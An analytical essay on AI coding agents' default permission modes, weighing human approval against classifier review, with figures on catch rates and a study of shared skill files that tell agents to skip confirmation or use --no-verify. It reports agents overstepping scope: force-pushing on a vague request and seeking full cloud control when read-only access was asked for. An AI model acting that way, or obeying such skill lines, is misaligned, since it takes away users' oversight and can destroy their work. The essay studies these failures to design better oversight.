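*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something, such as organ donation or a savings plan, with people who had to opt out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who took it by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 cases and unclear in ten, and in the other two people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

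Earlier research offered three explanations, and Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each one applied to each study:

- Leaving the default takes effort.
- People take the default as advice from whoever set it.
- People treat the default as something they already have, so the alternatives look like losses.

Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo. The effort needed to change a default made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. In Claude Code, changing the mode takes one keystroke, so implied advice probably influences users more than effort does. A newcomer who has never thought about shell permissions can reasonably assume that the vendor picked a sensible mode.

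People also keep defaults because they give the choice little attention. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found in four experiments that defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and almost none when they had longer. Developers who open a coding agent usually want to start on a task, so few are likely to spend long choosing a permission mode.

### When a default is better than a forced choice

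A vendor could also have no default and make every user pick a setting. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large US financial company that had done this with its retirement savings plan. Until November 1997, new employees had to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join. The company then switched to telephone enrollment, and anyone who didn't call stayed out. Three months after starting work, employees who had been forced to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to have joined than those hired under the telephone system. Many of those who didn't call had evidently not decided against saving.

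Reminders seem to be a weak substitute for a good default. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not joined the plan. Only 3.3% of the 123 who answered joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer.

Carroll and colleagues built a model in which each person has a different ideal savings rate, leaving the default is more trouble on some days than on others, and people procrastinate. The best policy depends on how much people differ and how badly they procrastinate:

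- If people have similar needs and procrastinate little, the default should sit in the middle of the range.
- If their needs differ widely and they procrastinate little, it should sit toward one end, so that the people it suits worst leave at once.
- If they procrastinate badly, everyone should have to choose, even when their needs differ only slightly.

The model assumes people know what suits them. Where they don't, as with picking investments, Carroll and colleagues favor a good default. They suggest requiring employees to choose how much to save, but giving them a default investment unless they ask for another.

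Developers differ widely in how much autonomy they grant and what their agents can access, which favors requiring them to choose a setting. But few know how many of their agent's mistakes they catch, which favors a default. A coding tool could therefore split the decision by asking users what they do know, such as whether the agent has production credentials and whether the files are backed up, and then choosing the reviewer for them.

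The model also assumes that people who leave a default move to a setting that suits them better. Manual approval was a default at one end of the range, and the users it annoyed most did leave it. Many of them switched to bypass mode, which is a good choice in a sandbox but a bad one on a computer with files that aren't backed up.

### How Claude Code's default changed

Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" but conceded that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later. On August 14, Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that the change had taken effect. The effect on users depended on their plan and existing settings.

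| User's situation in August 2026 | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- |
| Pro, Max or Team plan, no default chosen | Showed a notice and started new sessions in auto mode |
| Pro, Max or Team plan, a different default chosen | Could show a one-time prompt offering the switch |
| Default pinned in the organization's managed settings | Changed nothing |
| Enterprise plan, or access through the API or a cloud provider | Left auto mode off unless someone turned it on |

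Version 2.1.283 ended the exception for Enterprise and API users by making auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. That version was out by September 28, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organizations.

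An organization's administrators can set `defaultMode` in the managed settings to fix the mode in which sessions start, or use `disableAutoMode` to remove auto mode. Users can normally still switch modes during a session. An organization can also add an *ask rule* for certain actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then doesn't approve those actions automatically in any mode, even bypass mode.

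Anthropic asked users who had shown a preference whether to switch, and switched the rest automatically. This respects earlier choices, but the users it switched automatically were mostly using manual approval, since that was the old default.

### What Codex, Kiro and Copilot start with

Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone turns on Auto-review, according to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation. The sandbox is on by default, so most actions don't need approval. *Running Codex safely* includes OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, which turns on Auto-review and adds known development folders to the sandbox.

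Kiro and Copilot also default to manual approval, though company administrators can choose a different starting mode for Copilot. Kiro's classifier-reviewed mode is available only to paying customers in two cloud regions, and Giri and Raina say that Kiro charges the customer's plan for each review. A fee gives users a small reason to prefer bypass mode, which costs nothing. Anthropic stopped charging for its classifier on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans when it announced the new default.

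The published figures for Codex and Kiro give a rough idea of how much each setting asks of the user.

| Product and setting | Requests to the user per 10,000 actions |
| --- | --- |
| Kiro's command-line tool, before Approve for me | 1,580 |
| Kiro with Approve for me | About 60 |
| Codex, user approves | 720 |
| Codex with Auto-review | 3 |

These numbers come from different users doing different work, and OpenAI describes its figures as illustrative. The first row is also lower than Kiro's actual default would produce, because it includes some sessions run in bypass mode, which has no prompts. Even so, Codex's sandbox alone seems to spare users many prompts, and adding a second model removes nearly all the rest.

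### The argument for a classifier

Anthropic argues for the new default on the grounds that users review prompts poorly, many already work in bypass mode, and a classifier catches more harmful actions than users do.

The main evidence that users review commands poorly is the experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is fair to call the experiment artificial, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still catch only 54%, well below the 83% that Anthropic measured for its classifier on real mistakes. Only unusually careful people are an exception, and Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

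The popularity of bypass mode is a good reason to offer a classifier but a weaker reason to make it the default, because changing the default does little for people who already use bypass mode. Those who had set bypass mode as their default kept it unless they accepted Anthropic's offer to switch. The people who lost their permission prompts were those who had never touched the setting. The new default reduces the use of bypass mode mainly if it stops new users from switching to it later.

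Vendors believe that a default with fewer approval prompts will keep more users out of bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with approvals pushes Codex users to Full Access, and Giri and Raina say that many Kiro users turned on `trust-all-tools` after enough prompts. Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypass mode. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. A much better test would be to compare how many people end up in bypass mode among those who joined shortly before and shortly after August 14.

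### What the classifier misses

The 83% catch rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the classifier missed, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had later flagged. The sample therefore omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognize.

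In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the classifier treats the vague request as permission. Users of auto mode answer fewer prompts, but their safety depends more on how precisely they word their requests.

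The classifier catches some mistakes that a busy person could easily approve. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier flagged the mismatch. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, so it doesn't show how often the classifier catches such mistakes.

Anthropic could also have made the classifier stricter. Its first stage is a fast filter that judges each action and is instructed to lean toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged.

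| | Harmless actions blocked | Real harmful actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the mode much less annoying, but the mode then misses more harmful actions. Under the cost model's assumptions, using the filter alone would be cheaper once a harmful action could cost more than about $39,000. A stricter classifier might therefore be a better default for work with production access, even though it would be very annoying for everyday coding.

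### Shared errors and lost practice

Replacing a human reviewer with a model creates a new risk that the agent and its reviewer will make the same mistake. Both often come from the same company. Anthropic's auto mode ran its classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company described the design, and OpenAI's Auto-review launched with GPT-5.4. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, a similar model may do the same.

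Anthropic's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decisions. This removes one source of shared error, but the classifier and the agent can still misread the user's request in the same way. The 52 real actions are the most relevant evidence because they were all mistakes Claude had made. The classifier missed 17% of them, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Shared errors could explain this gap, but so could the differences between the two kinds of action.

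A classifier can also make the same mistake for many users at once. Human review protects any one person poorly, but its mistakes vary more from user to user. Suppose a malicious software package leads the agents of 1,000 developers to propose the same dangerous command. If each developer has a 13.6% chance of refusing it, about 136 will stop it, and one of them may warn the others. A classifier that doesn't recognize the command will probably approve it for nearly all of them.

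The other long-term worry is that people will lose the ability to supervise. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, Auto-review denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, a developer who would have answered 100 prompts a day under manual approval would get a question about once every two and a half days.

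Asking users so rarely could make their answers better or worse. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and it is among the three that reach the user, the user has to spot one harmful action in three instead of one in 720, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. But a user who hasn't looked at the session for two days may no longer know what the agent is working on. No published study appears to have measured whether developers lose skill when they are asked so rarely. Answering hundreds of routine prompts may not teach them much either, because people seldom find out which approvals were mistakes.

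### Whose interest the default serves

Vendors gain when agents run longer without stopping, because customers get more done and use more of what the vendor sells. Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, though the busiest developers may have been the first to turn it on. Anthropic would also suffer if its default destroyed customers' work, but its commercial interest in longer runs is still a reason to look closely at which tests it chose to run. An independent test by Ji and colleagues on deliberately ambiguous tasks found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

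For high-risk work, the best default could depend on the classifier's true catch rate. In the cost model's production case, suppose careful users catch 90% of harmful actions and the rest catch 17%. If the classifier catches 83%, manual approval is the better single default only when more than 90% of users are careful. If the classifier catches 50%, that threshold falls to about 45%. Anthropic's test suggests that careful users are a small minority, so a classifier is probably the better default even under pessimistic assumptions about its accuracy. Careful users, though, could be much worse off with it than with manual approval.

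Neither company presents its reviewer as sufficient on its own. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and warn against treating it as a security guarantee. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

The advice to use a default that rarely asks for approval, and to supervise risky work more closely, can be reconciled with the claim that people review poorly. Someone who decides to watch one risky migration is probably more alert than someone answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. But the advice relies on users noticing for themselves that the work has become risky, and a default that rarely asks them anything gives them little help.

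### Other designs and what they ask of users

A *sandbox* requires the least attention because it limits the damage even when nobody is watching. However, users have to set it up and deal with tasks that need something outside it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex reduces this work by running in two phases, according to OpenAI's documentation. The setup phase can use the network and stored secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. After reading Anthropic's results, Willison wrote that he was more determined to find productive ways to run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

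A sandbox and a classifier work well together. Routine work runs inside the sandbox without review, and the classifier reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, as in Codex's Auto-review. This combination requires almost no day-to-day effort from the user, which makes it a strong candidate for a default. But it doesn't protect the project's own files, since the agent has to be able to change them.

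A tool could also limit the agent's permissions to what each task appears to need, but those needs are hard to predict. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), one model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku did so in 11%, but it was more likely to grant access that a task didn't need. When a permission is missing, the task fails or the user has to grant it. One extra request every five to nine tasks is a light burden, but a user whose task is stuck will be tempted to approve it.

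Approving a *plan* requires one careful reading per task, when the user is thinking about the work. The user must also anticipate steps that the agent may add later, and several of the recorded losses came from cleanup steps that the plan didn't mention. Plans might be more useful as evidence for a classifier. If an approved plan names the branches to delete, the classifier doesn't have to infer what "clean up" covers. This would address the classifier's most common kind of error, though nobody seems to have tested it.

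Prompting only for irreversible actions asks for the user's judgment only where it matters most. About 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's API data appeared irreversible. That would mean around 80 prompts per 10,000 actions, a ninth as many as Codex users would see without Auto-review. Users would still have to recognize a bad command. The tool would also have to identify which actions are irreversible, and a destructive command can run under a harmless name.

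*Easy undo* requires nothing from the user beforehand, but the user has to notice the damage while an old copy still exists. Git already provides this for committed code. Automatic snapshots of everything the agent can write to would extend it to uncommitted changes and other files. They would have let several of the users who lost data recover it, but they can't undo the leak of a password.

### Permissions set by a team

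An employer can make the decision for individual developers. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of allowed commands. This shifts most of the work from users to whoever writes the settings. One security specialist can spend a day on rules that hundreds of developers would never write for themselves, but a mistake in those rules affects everyone.

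Teams also find it hard to turn their policies into settings. Many write security rules in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reads as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of these rules a built-in permission control could enforce. An automated count put the share at 16.6%, but people who checked a sample of the matches confirmed only about a third, so the true share may be nearer 6%. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect file contents. For most of their written rules, teams therefore depend on the agent to follow them or on a reviewer that understands them.

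A more ambitious design would choose the setting based on how well each user reviews commands. The tool would occasionally plant dangerous-looking commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, and switch users who kept approving them to a setting where a classifier reviews commands instead. Users wouldn't have to estimate how many dangerous commands they catch, a task they do badly.

This design would reward many developers for failing the planted prompts, because they would then get fewer prompts, which is what they want. By contrast, a driver who ignores a car's warnings loses automatic steering, which is unpleasant. The tool could avoid this problem by also restricting what the agent can access. Employees might also object if their employer could see the scores, and one person's score would be imprecise. The method seems best suited to comparing two poor options for a whole team, or to deciding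 who should review production changes.

### Shared instructions that tell agents not to ask

Text that the user has never read can weaken even a well-chosen default. Coding agents can load *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions built around a file called `SKILL.md`. Developers copy these skills from one another. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, October 2026) covers 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. About one in 17 contained at least one line that loosened human oversight, such as "proceed without asking the user". Roughly three times as many contained a line that tightened it.

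Sanko and Tian searched for 36 kinds of phrase about oversight and found 1.37 million candidate lines. They labelled 2,097 by hand, with a language model as a second coder for 1,000 of them, and trained software to classify the rest. In a separate test, the software found 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged were correct. The true share of skills with such a line is therefore more likely above one in 17 than below it.

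Among lines that loosened limits on the agent, the most common kind, at 34%, was an instruction to use an option such as `--yes`, which answers a program's prompts in advance. Another 27% were instructions to skip confirmation, and 16% were instructions not to stop. Most of these lines are meant to let a workflow run smoothly, which is reasonable in an automated test on a disposable server, but 70% of all the loosening lines applied everywhere.

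Lines that loosened oversight were more common in some types of skills where mistakes could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that installed packages or used `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such a line. They were also less likely to contain one that tightened oversight. Skills with openly destructive commands were no more likely than others to loosen oversight.

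A skill can't turn off a permission prompt that Claude Code or Codex enforces. It can remove checks that only another instruction requires, and it can tell the agent to bypass others, for example by committing code with `--no-verify`, which skips the project's automatic checks. A user in manual approval would see that command but might not know what the option does. Classifiers should stop some of these actions. Anthropic's is designed to block an agent from retrying a failed deployment with its safety check turned off, and Giri and Raina show Kiro's classifier blocking a command that would have disabled a project's Git checks. Sanko and Tian studied the text of skills, not what agents did after reading it, so the resulting damage is unknown.

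Existing security scanners help only a little in finding lines that loosen oversight, because they look for malicious code and these lines usually aren't malicious. Sanko and Tian tested two scanners. The better one caught 46% of the lines that loosened oversight, but most of its warnings were false. About a quarter of them concerned lines that tightened oversight. When Sanko and Tian gave the language model behind the scanners their own definitions, it caught 61%, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

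Fixing the most popular skills may be more practical than scanning all of them. Of the groups of near-identical skills with lines that loosen oversight, 2.4% accounted for half of all copies of such skills, and 93% of edited versions left the original's oversight instructions unchanged. Correcting the original would therefore reach most people who copy a skill afterwards, but existing copies would keep the old line until someone updated them.
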